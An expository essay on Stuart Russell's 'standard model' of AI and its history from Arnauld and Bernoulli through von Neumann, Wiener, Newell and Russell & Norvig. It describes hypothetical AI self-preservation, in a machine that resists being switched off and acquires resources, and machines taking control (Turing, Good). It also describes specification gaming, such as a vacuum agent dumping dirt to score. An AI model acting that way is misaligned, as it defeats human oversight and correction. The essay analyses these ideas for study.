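# The standard model of AI: intelligence as the achievement of fixed objectives, and what "power" means under it

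## What the standard model says

The standard model of artificial intelligence is the practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and judging its intelligence by how well its actions can be expected to achieve that objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the name in print in 2019, but the practice is decades older. Satellite navigation, chess programs and spam filters all work this way. Russell named the model to argue that it is a mistake, and he later drew a definition of power from it. Both the argument and the definition depend on a few terms that have exact meanings in AI.

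### Agents, objectives and policies

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies the word to humans, robots, software, corporations, nations and thermostats. A thermostat qualifies because it perceives a temperature and switches a boiler on or off. Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the AI term does not imply acting for somebody else, as the word does in ordinary English when applied to an estate agent.

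An objective is whatever measures the agent's success. It can be a goal to reach or a number to minimize or maximize. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to heat below 19 degrees and otherwise stay off. A chess policy has to cover too many positions to list, so a program works out each move when the position comes up.

### Choosing under uncertainty

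Few actions guarantee their result. To compare risky actions, decision theorists give every outcome a number, its utility, that measures how good the outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), gives the example of a trip to the airport. He has a flight from Paris at 2:15 p.m. on Tuesday, lives about 45 minutes from the terminal and plans to leave home around 11:30. He could be surer of catching the flight if he left on Monday and spent the night in the departure lounge. Russell doesn't assign point values to these outcomes, so the ones here are invented. Catching the flight is worth 100 points and missing it 0, each hour of waiting subtracts 2 points, and a night in the lounge subtracts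 30.

| Leave home | Chance of catching the flight | Cost of waiting | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 99.9% | 30 | 99.9 − 30 = 69.9 |
| Tuesday, 11:30 a.m. | 95% | 2 | 95 − 2 = 93 |
| Tuesday, 1:00 p.m. | 40% | 0 | 40 − 0 = 40 |

Leaving at 11:30 scores highest, though it is not the safest choice. Suppose instead that the traveller is carrying a donor organ, and catching the flight is worth 1,000 points. Leaving at 11:30 then scores 948 and leaving on Monday scores 969, so the rational plan is now to leave on Monday and spend the night in the lounge. Only the objective has changed, since the traffic and the taxis are the same. The calculation does not test whether the objective is a good one.

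### The definition and its name

Russell writes that machines are intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve ...". He gives the same definition for humans, with "our" in place of "their".

The phrase "can be expected" means that an agent gets credit for what was likely to work given what it had perceived, so a traveller who left at 11:30 and got stuck behind a crash still acted intelligently. "To the extent" makes intelligence a matter of degree. Russell's simplest example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in straight runs broken up by random tumbles. It swims for longer and tumbles less when it senses rising glucose, and does the opposite when glucose falls. This behaviour tends to get it fed, so the bacterium has some intelligence in this sense, but very little, because it would never learn to stop following glucose trails even if every one led to poison.

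These degrees do not form a single scale for ranking all machines. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a magazine article adapted from the book, Russell (2019) calls it meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, with that of Google's search engine, because they do different jobs.

Machines, unlike people, have no objectives of their own, so somebody has to supply them. Supplying an objective turns the definition of intelligence into a method for building intelligent machines. Russell named this whole scheme, including the supplied objective, the standard model. He presented it as common to AI and several other fields. Control engineers, who design the systems that steer jumbo jets and run insulin pumps, minimise a cost function that typically measures deviation from some desired behaviour. Statisticians minimise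 expected loss, operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards, and economists maximise utility, welfare or profit.

### The same pattern in three systems

A route planner is the simplest case. Its designers give it a map, a test for whether it has reached the goal, and a quantity to minimise, such as travel time. If the motorway route takes 12 + 9 = 21 minutes and the route through town takes 7 + 8 + 5 = 20, the planner returns the town route. The planner treats the world as deterministic, meaning that each action has one known result, so a list of turns is a complete answer.

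A list of turns is not enough for a warehouse robot whose wheels sometimes slip. It needs a policy, because it cannot know in advance which situations it will end up in. In reinforcement learning the system finds a policy by trial and error. The designers supply a reward function, which gives a number for each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. From time *t* onwards the quantity that counts is the discounted sum

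G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The best policy is the one that makes the expected value of G largest. The discount factor can look like a technical detail, but it is part of the objective. Let the robot choose between a reward of 7 on the next step and a reward of 10 three steps after that. With γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, and the robot should wait. With γ = 0.8 it is worth 5.12, and the robot should take the 7. The framing is still current: Farahmand (2025), in a draft textbook, introduces reinforcement learning as the question of how an intelligent system should act to maximise some notion of long-term performance.

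The third system is a classifier, which does not look like an agent. A spam filter takes in an email and outputs a label. Its objective is a loss function, which measures how wrong a label is, and training adjusts the filter until the average loss over many example emails is small. The filter's behaviour again depends on the numbers in its objective. Suppose the loss is 10 for junking a genuine email and 1 for letting spam through. For an email with an 80% chance of being spam, junking has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and delivering has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the filter should deliver it. If both losses are 1, it should junk the same email.

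The route planner uses its goal and its costs every time it runs. The training procedure used a loss function to shape the spam filter, but the finished filter does not use that function when it runs. Russell allows for this in *The Future of AI*, a 2021 lecture at Berkeley, where he notes that the objective "need not be explicitly represented in the agent". This is easy to miss in popular summaries. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Russell about the book, describes the objective in its show notes as completely known and explicitly stated. People do state it explicitly in the training code, but the finished system need not contain a copy.

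### What "fixed" means

In the 2022 essay, Russell describes the standard model as optimising a "fixed, known objective". An objective is fixed in this sense if the designers set it in advance and the machine treats it as complete and correct, so evidence about what people want does not change it while the machine is operating.

A reinforcement learner may begin by acting at random and end up as an expert, but its reward function stays the same. It may also be very uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions. AI researchers have built that kind of uncertainty into their systems since the 1980s. As Russell points out, though, they have continued to assume perfect knowledge of the objective.

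Suppose a driver using satellite navigation keeps leaving the motorway for the coast road. This is evidence that the driver cares about more than speed, but a planner with a fixed objective uses each detour only to update the car's position. It recalculates the fastest route from there, however many times this happens, and never takes the view into account. The driver can type in a new destination, but that only gives the planner another fixed objective.

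Russell says that designers who are unsure what people want can average over the possibilities when nothing can resolve the doubt, but that this fails when the machine could get more evidence. To take an invented example, suppose a robot is to bring someone a drink, and there is a 60% chance that they prefer coffee and a 40% chance that they prefer tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot has no way of finding out which they prefer, it should bring coffee, for an expected value of 0.6, and it loses nothing by working from the averaged objective "coffee is worth 0.6, tea is worth 0.4".

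Suppose the robot can ask the person what they want, but asking lowers its score by 0.1. A robot that acts on the answer gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For a robot with the averaged objective, coffee is still worth 0.6 whatever the person replies, so it never asks, because asking would only reduce its score to 0.5.

A designer could avoid this by making the objective "bring whichever drink the person prefers" and treating the preference as an unknown fact about the world, so that the robot would ask. Russell proposes something close to this in place of the standard model, which shows that he does not object to optimisation itself. For him, the main difference between the two approaches is whether the machine gets information about preferences from people at run time. A chess program needs no such information because the rules define winning, but a system that recommends medical treatments needs a great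 deal, because patients, families, doctors and insurers want different things and nobody knows at the outset what they all are.

In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's best-known textbook, Russell and Norvig (2020) no longer assume in their basic definition of an AI system that the agent's objective is fixed and known.

### Definition, method and prediction

Discussions of the standard model often merge a definition of intelligence, a way of building machines and a prediction about what those machines will do. Russell's summary in *Human Compatible* combines the last two: "we build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go".

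The definition concerns a system's results, whatever mechanism produces them. Russell observes that an eyelid that shuts before a finger reaches the eye does the rational thing without calculating expected utility. Similarly, a cyclist who has no brakes and must hit one wall at ten miles per hour or another at twenty picks the slower crash without multiplying anything. Russell therefore calls maximising expected utility "a purely external description" of a rational entity. Brains and neural networks contain nothing that looks like a utility function, but this is not evidence against the definition. Nor can we infer how a system works internally from the fact that it is intelligent in this sense.

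The method is to write down an objective and use search or training to find behaviour that scores well on it. Engineers can use this method without accepting the definition of intelligence as the achievement of fixed objectives. For example, someone who thinks intelligence means thinking as humans do can still train a spam filter by minimising a loss. The method can fail to achieve the stated objective if training produces a system that scores well on the training examples but behaves differently after training.

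The contentious part is Russell's prediction that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will take pre-emptive steps to ensure it succeeds, including acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. He argues in the magazine article that switching such a machine off would not work, because it would have foreseen the attempt and acted to prevent it. It would do this even without a will to live, because it would know that being switched off would make it fail at its objective.

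This follows from the definition and the method only if three further conditions hold. The machine must steadily pursue the objective its designers wrote down, or some other objective. Its picture of the world must include the off switch and the people who might use it. And it must be able to act in a way that affects them. A spam filter fails the last two conditions, since it has no representation of its own switch and can only output labels. A route planner fails them too. A definition of intelligence can't settle whether more capable systems meet all three conditions, because that depends on how those systems work.

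### Power

Within the standard model, Russell wrote in 2022, power means "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". This is closely related to intelligence, understood as how well an agent's actions can serve its objectives, because success may depend on what other agents do. The traveller who leaves at 11:30 will probably catch the flight, but a taxi strike could prevent it. A traveller who lives next door to the terminal catches it whether or not the drivers strike, and to that extent has more power, without needing any wish to dominate them.

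## From rational choice to goal-seeking machines, 1662 to 1965

Russell's definitions of intelligence and power both take an agent's objectives as given. He traces this way of thinking back to Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. He assumes that end, asks what would bring it about, and works backwards until he reaches something he can do immediately. If a step proves impossible, such as one that needs money he cannot get, he gives up the search. Aristotle compares the procedure to analysing a construction in geometry, where the last step found is the first one carried out.

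He also thought reason could guide how to live. Later in the same work, he describes practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about the good life in general, not only about health or strength. But decision theorists, and after them AI researchers, turned his account of means into mathematics.

### Odds and utilities

Aristotle's doctor has no way to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely large one. In 1662 Arnauld and Nicole offered a rule for this in *Logic*, a French handbook of clear thinking. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* names Antoine Arnauld, a theologian, as the main author.) They said people should consider how probable an outcome is as well as how good or bad it would be, and complained that most forget the probability. Their example is a princess who heard that a collapsing roof had crushed some people and then refused to enter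 any house without first having the roof inspected.

Their worked example is a game in which ten men stake a crown each and one of them takes the lot. Each player has one chance in ten of gaining nine crowns and nine chances in ten of losing one:

(1/10 × 9) − (9/10 × 1) = 0

The game is fair, but if an organiser keeps a tenth of the pot, as lottery organisers usually did, the winner gains only eight crowns and each player can expect to lose a tenth of a crown. Arnauld and Nicole applied the same reasoning to fear. They reckoned that lightning kills at most one person in two million, so people should fear it very little. They made an exception for salvation, which they held to be infinitely good, so that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything in this world.

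In this calculation, a crown counts the same for everybody. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued against this in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738). He imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He reasoned that the two men value the ticket differently because, although a thing has the same price for everyone, its utility depends on the circumstances of the person who gets it.

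Bernoulli supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth one already has. Adding up these gains makes utility the logarithm of wealth. A gamble with equal chances of leaving someone with either of two fortunes is then worth the same as having the square root of their product for certain. To put invented figures on his example, suppose the poor man owns 100 ducats and the rich man 100,000.

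| Choice | Possible final fortune | Average in ducats | Certain fortune with the same utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor man keeps the ticket | 100 or 20,100 | 10,100 | 1,418 |
| Poor man sells it for 9,000 | 9,100 | 9,100 | 9,100 |
| Rich man does not buy | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Rich man buys it for 9,000 | 91,000 or 111,000 | 101,000 | 100,504 |

Judging by average utility, the poor man should sell the ticket and the rich man should buy it, even though keeping it would bring the poor man more ducats on average. Bernoulli explained marine insurance in the same way. A merchant has a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and an insurer wants 800 rubles to cover it. The premium exceeds the expected loss of 500 rubles, but the merchant should still pay it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles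 should take the business.

A puzzle from his cousin Nicolas had set him thinking. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each throw adds half a ducat to the expected payment, so the total is infinite, but no reasonable person would pay even twenty ducats to take Paul's place. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth two ducats to someone who owns nothing and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

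Bernoulli's logarithm was a guess about people in general. Ten years earlier, Gabriel Cramer, another Swiss mathematician, had used a square root to give the same game a finite value. Bernoulli allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats but needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom, and so values that sum more than a poorer man would. Neither mathematician could measure a particular person's utilities or show that the numbers measured anything.

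### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, approached the matter from the other end in 1944, in a book mostly about games, where a player may have to guard against the worst an opponent can do. They began with an agent's preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and worked out when numbers could represent those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions, or axioms:

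- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, and changing nothing else, never makes the lottery worse.

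The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function under which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The method for finding that function is a series of choices. Take someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Now offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as prizes, and vary the odds until they have no preference. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok has a utility of

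(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.75

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as it is with temperature scales, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff is at 5, Bangkok is at 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

How far the axioms bind a rational person is disputed. The usual defence of Transitivity is that anyone who breaks it can be made to lose money repeatedly. Someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A ends up with A again, minus the fee, and the cycle can be repeated. Continuity rules out Arnauld and Nicole's view of salvation, on which no lottery offering a real chance of an infinite good could be merely as good as a worldly pleasure. Some people also feel that no odds would justify risking their life for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that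 the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

Independence has caused the most trouble. The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices like the following in the early 1950s, with one ticket drawn from a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
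| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose Lottery 2 over Lottery 1, because they don't want to risk losing a certain $2,400, and then choose Lottery 3 over Lottery 4. But the last column is the same for both lotteries in each pair, and without that column the two pairs offer the same choice. No assignment of utilities to $0, $2,400 and $2,500 yields both preferences. Decision theorists have never agreed whether these people are making a mistake or Independence is too strict a requirement.

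Even when an agent satisfies every axiom, the theorem only derives a utility function from preferences the agent already has. It doesn't determine what the agent should prefer, and an agent that wanted only to be stung by wasps could satisfy the axioms. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to write down an objective and install it in a machine. Suppose a designer wants a navigation system to use a driver's own utility function. The theorem guarantees that one exists if the driver already has consistent preferences over every lottery between possible journeys, covering lateness, tolls, scenery and whatever else matters. To find it, the designer would have to ask the driver about all those preferences. The designer could instead enter "minimise travel time", which is also a utility function, but there is no reason to think it is the driver's.

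When there are several drivers, adding their utilities together requires a further assumption about how they compare, because each person's utilities only measure that person's preferences relative to one another. Two people can give identical answers about Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad of three bad options.

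### Losses, guns and convoys

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, gave statistics a similar structure between 1939 and 1950. Statisticians had mostly seen their work as drawing conclusions from data, but Wald treated it as choosing an action when the state of the world is unknown. He added a loss function, which assigns a loss to each action in each state. In an invented example, an inspector must accept or reject a batch of shells. Accepting a bad batch gives a loss of 20, and rejecting a good one gives a loss of 5. If one batch in ten is bad, the calculation used for the spam filter gives an expected loss of 2 for accepting and 4.5 for rejecting, so the inspector should accept. An inspector with no idea how many batches are bad might prefer to reject, since the loss then can't exceed 5. The decision therefore depends on how the inspector handles ignorance about the world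 as well as on the loss function.

During the Second World War, mathematicians faced many decisions of this type. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes many seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gun has to point at where the aircraft will be. Wiener looked for the prediction rule with the smallest average squared error, which made the mathematics tractable. Squared error was a stand-in for what the gunners wanted, which was to shoot down aircraft. It counts a miss of 200 metres four times as much as a miss of 100, though neither shell would bring down the aircraft.

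Operations research, the scientific study of how to run military and later industrial operations, developed in the same years, and its practitioners learned early that the choice of measure could matter more than the calculation. Philip Morse and George Kimball, who worked on it for the US Navy, described how anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships looked like a waste of equipment because they shot down only about 4% of attacking aircraft. But the guns were there to protect the ships, and by that measure they were well worth having, since about 10% of the attacked ships that fired back were sunk, compared with about 25% of those that did not.

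In peacetime, people applied the same methods to factories, transport and food. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, a review of Benjamin Recht's history of mathematical rationality, describes an early search for the cheapest adequate diet. The resulting diet cost less than $40 a year and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans.

### Purpose as feedback

Wiener and Bigelow's gun work also led them to a theory of purpose, which they published with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in 1943 as *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Scientists had grown wary of explaining behaviour by its goal, since a future event cannot cause a present one. The three proposed that a goal can guide behaviour without any such backward causation if the system keeps receiving signals about how far it is from the goal and acts to reduce the difference, a process called negative feedback.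 In this sense, a torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship's engines has a purpose, but a clock does not, because its movement is not directed at any final condition.

They distinguished behaviour that is corrected along the way from behaviour that is not, such as the strike of a frog at a fly, which the frog does not adjust once it has begun. They also pointed out that feedback can go wrong. A patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water overshoots, overcorrects, and swings back and forth until the water spills, much as a badly tuned gun turret oscillates around its target.

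The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people often look for things that do not exist, which cannot send back signals. This is a good objection to the torpedo as a model of human purpose. A system can avoid the problem by storing a description of its goal and comparing that description with its present situation. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw built the General Problem Solver this way in the late 1950s.

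### Means-ends analysis

Newell and Simon had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in logic. The General Problem Solver was meant to work on many kinds of problem. A person supplied a starting situation, a description of the desired one, a set of operators (the permitted actions) and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. The program then used a method its designers called means-ends analysis. It found a difference between the current situation and the desired one, looked up an operator that reduces such differences, and tried to apply it. If the operator could not yet be used, making it usable became a new goal.

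Its designers illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that the parent needs one, so the parent's next step is to telephone. Aristotle's doctor reasons the same way, working back from the end to something he can do now.

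In one symbolic logic problem, the program had to turn "R, and if not-P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". R was on the wrong side, so the program applied a rule that swaps the two halves of an "and" statement. The first half was now "if not-P then Q", but the target had an "or" there, so the program used another rule to turn it into "P or Q". Only the order of P and Q still differed from the target, so the program swapped them.

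This procedure doesn't use probability, and the program either reaches its goal or doesn't. The program was also less general than its name suggests. It did well on puzzles and logic exercises, but only after a person had described the situations in suitable symbols and picked out the useful differences.

### Samuel's scores and Bellman's equation

A checkers program needs more than a definition of winning, because on most moves it cannot search far enough ahead to reach the end of the game. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, dealt with this by scoring positions. According to *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, he built his first checkers program in 1952 and had one that learned by the late 1950s. It looked several moves ahead, assumed each side would choose its best move, and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as its lead in pieces and its freedom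 to move.

Suppose, with invented weights, the program scores each extra piece at 10, each extra available move at 2 and each central square at 3. A position where it is one piece up, has two fewer moves than its opponent and holds one central square scores 10 − 4 + 3 = 9. If looking further ahead shows that the position is worth 5, the score was too high. Over many comparisons, the program changed the weights to bring its immediate scores closer to the results of looking ahead. It could improve without a teacher by playing against a copy of itself.

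Samuel gave piece advantage a large, fixed weight that the program could not change. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, have explained why something like this was necessary. A program designed only to make its scores agree with one another can succeed by giving every position the same score, which would make it useless at checkers. The fixed weight made that outcome less likely by tying the scores to piece advantage, which usually goes with winning. So Samuel set the direction in which the program improved, even though it learned most of its scoring function itself.

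Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, put the relation between present scores and future ones into a general form. His 1957 book *Dynamic Programming* starts from the observation that whatever the first step of a best plan is, the rest of it must be the best plan from wherever that step leads. In modern notation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. R is the reward for taking action a in s, γ is the discount factor, and the sum is the average value of the situations s′ that might come next.

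Take the warehouse robot whose wheels slip. It is two squares from the loading dock across a wet floor, each attempt to move costs 1, and each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. There is no discounting, so γ = 1. On the square next to the dock,

V(near) = −1 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × V(near)

which gives V(near) = −1.25. The same calculation one square further back gives −2.5. A dry detour takes three certain moves and is worth −3, so the robot should cross the wet floor. If the wheels grip only half the time, the wet route is worth −4 and the robot should take the detour. It never has to list every possible sequence of slips, because each square's value already sums up everything that might happen after it.

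The method needs a value for every situation, which limits the size of the problems it can handle. Russell puts the practical limit of the algorithms from economics and operations research at about a million states, whereas backgammon has 10¹⁹ positions. Samuel's weighted sum was one way around this limit, because a few dozen weights can score positions the program has never encountered, but someone still has to supply R whichever method is used.

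### Good enough, or like a person

In papers of 1955 and 1956, Simon argued that real decision-makers lack the knowledge and computing power to maximise expected utility. Instead they *satisfice*, his word for settling on an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it, without working out the probability of every offer that might arrive. If no offer meets the price, they lower it.

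Working out exactly when to stop searching is a maximisation problem, and usually a harder one than the original, because it requires probabilities for options nobody has seen yet. Simon's seller needs only an acceptable price and a rule for changing it, so satisficing is not just maximising with the effort of searching included. A satisficer doesn't look for the best option but still has an objective, and the acceptable price can be as badly chosen as a reward function.

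Simon was also pursuing a more distant alternative, the imitation of human thought. He and Newell intended the General Problem Solver partly as a theory of how people solve problems. They asked students to talk aloud while working through logic exercises and compared the transcripts with the program's steps. By this test, if a student missed a short proof and followed a dead end, a program that did the same was a better theory than one that found the proof at once. Russell writes that some early research aimed to emulate human cognition, but that the notion of intelligence that won out was rationality, on which the standard model rests. The General Problem Solver could serve both aims because people and efficient programs often take similar steps on easy puzzles.

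### Turing, Wiener and Good

By 1957 Simon and Newell were predicting that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". A few of their contemporaries had begun to consider what would follow, including Alan Turing in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. Assuming for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, Turing expected them soon to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage.

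This argument rests on ability alone. Earlier in the lecture, Turing had suggested that a teacher might train a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, but he did not trace the danger to what the teacher might reward. Russell believes Turing had in mind a future where machines take control by pursuing fixed objectives that people have given them, but Turing's words fit just as well with machines that choose their own aims.

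In a 1960 article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener argued that people must be careful about the objectives they give machines. Machines that learn can outdo their designers, he wrote, as Samuel's program had when it learned to beat him. They also act so fast that people may see what is going wrong too late to stop it. If we cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener compared this danger to the story of the monkey's paw, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He also warned that a machine trained to win war games by their rules might secure a victory on points at the cost of national survival.

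Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that year. He argued that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". That is a fair answer to the fear that machines will develop desires of their own, but Wiener feared that people would give a machine the wrong goal and that it would faithfully pursue it. Samuel's position was stronger in practice, because no machine of 1960 could do much without detailed instructions from people who were free to change them.

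In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His definition does not imply that each generation would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

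Good opened the article by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the article is about how memory, meaning and networks of artificial neurons might make such a machine possible, and very little is about how to make it docile.

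## How the rational agent became the common definition of AI, 1982 to 2007

At the start of the 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about what they were trying to build. Some wanted machines that draw valid conclusions from statements in formal logic. Others, following Newell and Simon, wanted programs that go through the same steps as a human thinker. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum's group built expert systems, which apply large sets of if-then rules collected from specialists such as doctors. Later in the decade, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, and a few others argued that a machine could do the right thing without reasoning, by reacting directly to what it senses.

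Logic had already disappointed people, though it looked most like a general theory of thinking. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a proof method suited to computers, and for some years many researchers believed they had a general reasoning engine. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, recalls that within about five years resolution had turned out to be too weak for theorems that people find hard, and for tasks such as planning a robot's movements. He also describes a survey of researchers working on representing knowledge in computers. Some eighty of them sent long replies, and he could find no substantive question on which they agreed.

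### Newell's principle of rationality

Newell delivered *The Knowledge Level* as his address as first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and published a journal version in 1982. He proposed to describe an intelligent system by what it knows and what it wants, leaving out how it stores or processes either. Its behaviour can then be predicted from a single law, which Newell called the principle of rationality, under which an agent selects any action that it knows will lead to one of its goals.

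If a friend knows where a restaurant is and wants to meet you there, you can predict that she will turn up without knowing how her brain works. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer has to attribute to an agent to make such predictions correct. This makes the principle hard to refute with a single case, because if the friend doesn't appear, the observer can decide that she didn't know the address. Newell's safeguard is that an agent's goals are fairly stable and most of its knowledge is about a world the observer can also see.

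The principle doesn't define a best action. If two roads lead to the restaurant, both are acceptable. Newell added that an agent with two goals should prefer an action that serves both, but this doesn't help Russell's traveller, who can't be sure of catching the flight whatever the departure time. Newell accepted that such cases call for expected values or something similar.

Newell doubted that any extension would cover everything. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger that will kill him, and behind the other is a rival he will marry. A complete account of what the princess knows and wants would not reveal which door she picks. A utility function would determine her choice by ranking every outcome, but Newell thought this gave up on deriving the choice from goals and knowledge, because it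 writes the choice into the agent's preferences.

### Probability and preferences

Russell arrived at Stanford as a graduate student in 1982. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, remembers hearing arguments there that nobody could build expert systems with probability. One obstacle was the number of probabilities needed. Fully describing how 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient are related takes more than a million. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, reduced this number with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which facts directly influence others. If each of the 20 facts depends directly on at most three others, 160 probabilities are enough. Pearl's 1988 book convinced Russell that what he had learned about probability at Stanford was wrong, and that probability handled uncertainty much better than the Stanford group's rules did.

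The builders of Pathfinder, an expert system for pathologists, similarly changed their minds. They first tried other ways of handling uncertainty, then returned to probability and decision theory after their own experiments and proofs supported that approach. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 survey by Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, described AI and the decision sciences as fields with common roots and similar goals.

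Better beliefs don't by themselves determine what to do, or even what to think about next. In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992), Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, summed up the logicians' guidance to a reasoner as "If it's sound, do it!" From "it is raining", a program can soundly infer that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and it can go on making such inferences forever, because logic doesn't distinguish useful inferences from useless ones. People who built heuristic programs worked by a better rule, "If it seems useful, do it!", but they rarely defined "useful". Doyle proposed to define it as expected utility. A program should use logic to describe the inferences and actions open to it, and economics to choose the one with the highest expected utility.

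Doyle considered Newell's principle almost as indiscriminate as the logicians' rule. The goal "deliver the parcel" ranks delivery above non-delivery, but doesn't settle whether it is worth paying £5 to deliver it a day sooner. Newell had wanted choices to follow from goals and knowledge alone. Doyle held that they can't, because preference can't be defined in terms of goals and knowledge.

Like Russell, Doyle accepted that a choice can be rational without any calculation, so Brooks's robots could count as rational. Doyle also saw that an artificial agent's preferences might differ from its designer's. The designer might make a mistake or build agents to compete with each other, or the agent might change its own preferences with experience. He treated this as a distinction to keep in mind when applying the theory and did not warn about it.

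### The textbook definition

In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) turned the idea into a definition for students. An ideal rational agent takes whichever action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designers built in. An outside authority sets the performance measure, which is the standard of success. Russell and Norvig considered asking agents for an opinion of their own performance, but some agents couldn't answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they decide they never wanted what they failed to get.

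Rationality includes gathering information. An agent that crosses a busy road without looking acts irrationally, even though it saw no lorry, because looking first would have raised its expected score.

Their main example is an agent that vacuums a floor. One possible measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, and a more careful one also counts electricity and noise. They warn in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for". A clever agent scored on dirt would bring in a load every morning and quickly clean it up. The designers really want to measure how clean the floor is, which is harder than weighing dirt. In the same chapter they list goals for several other agents, including an English tutor that is meant to maximise the student's score on a test. The tutor could use much the same trick by drilling the student in the test questions and teaching little English.

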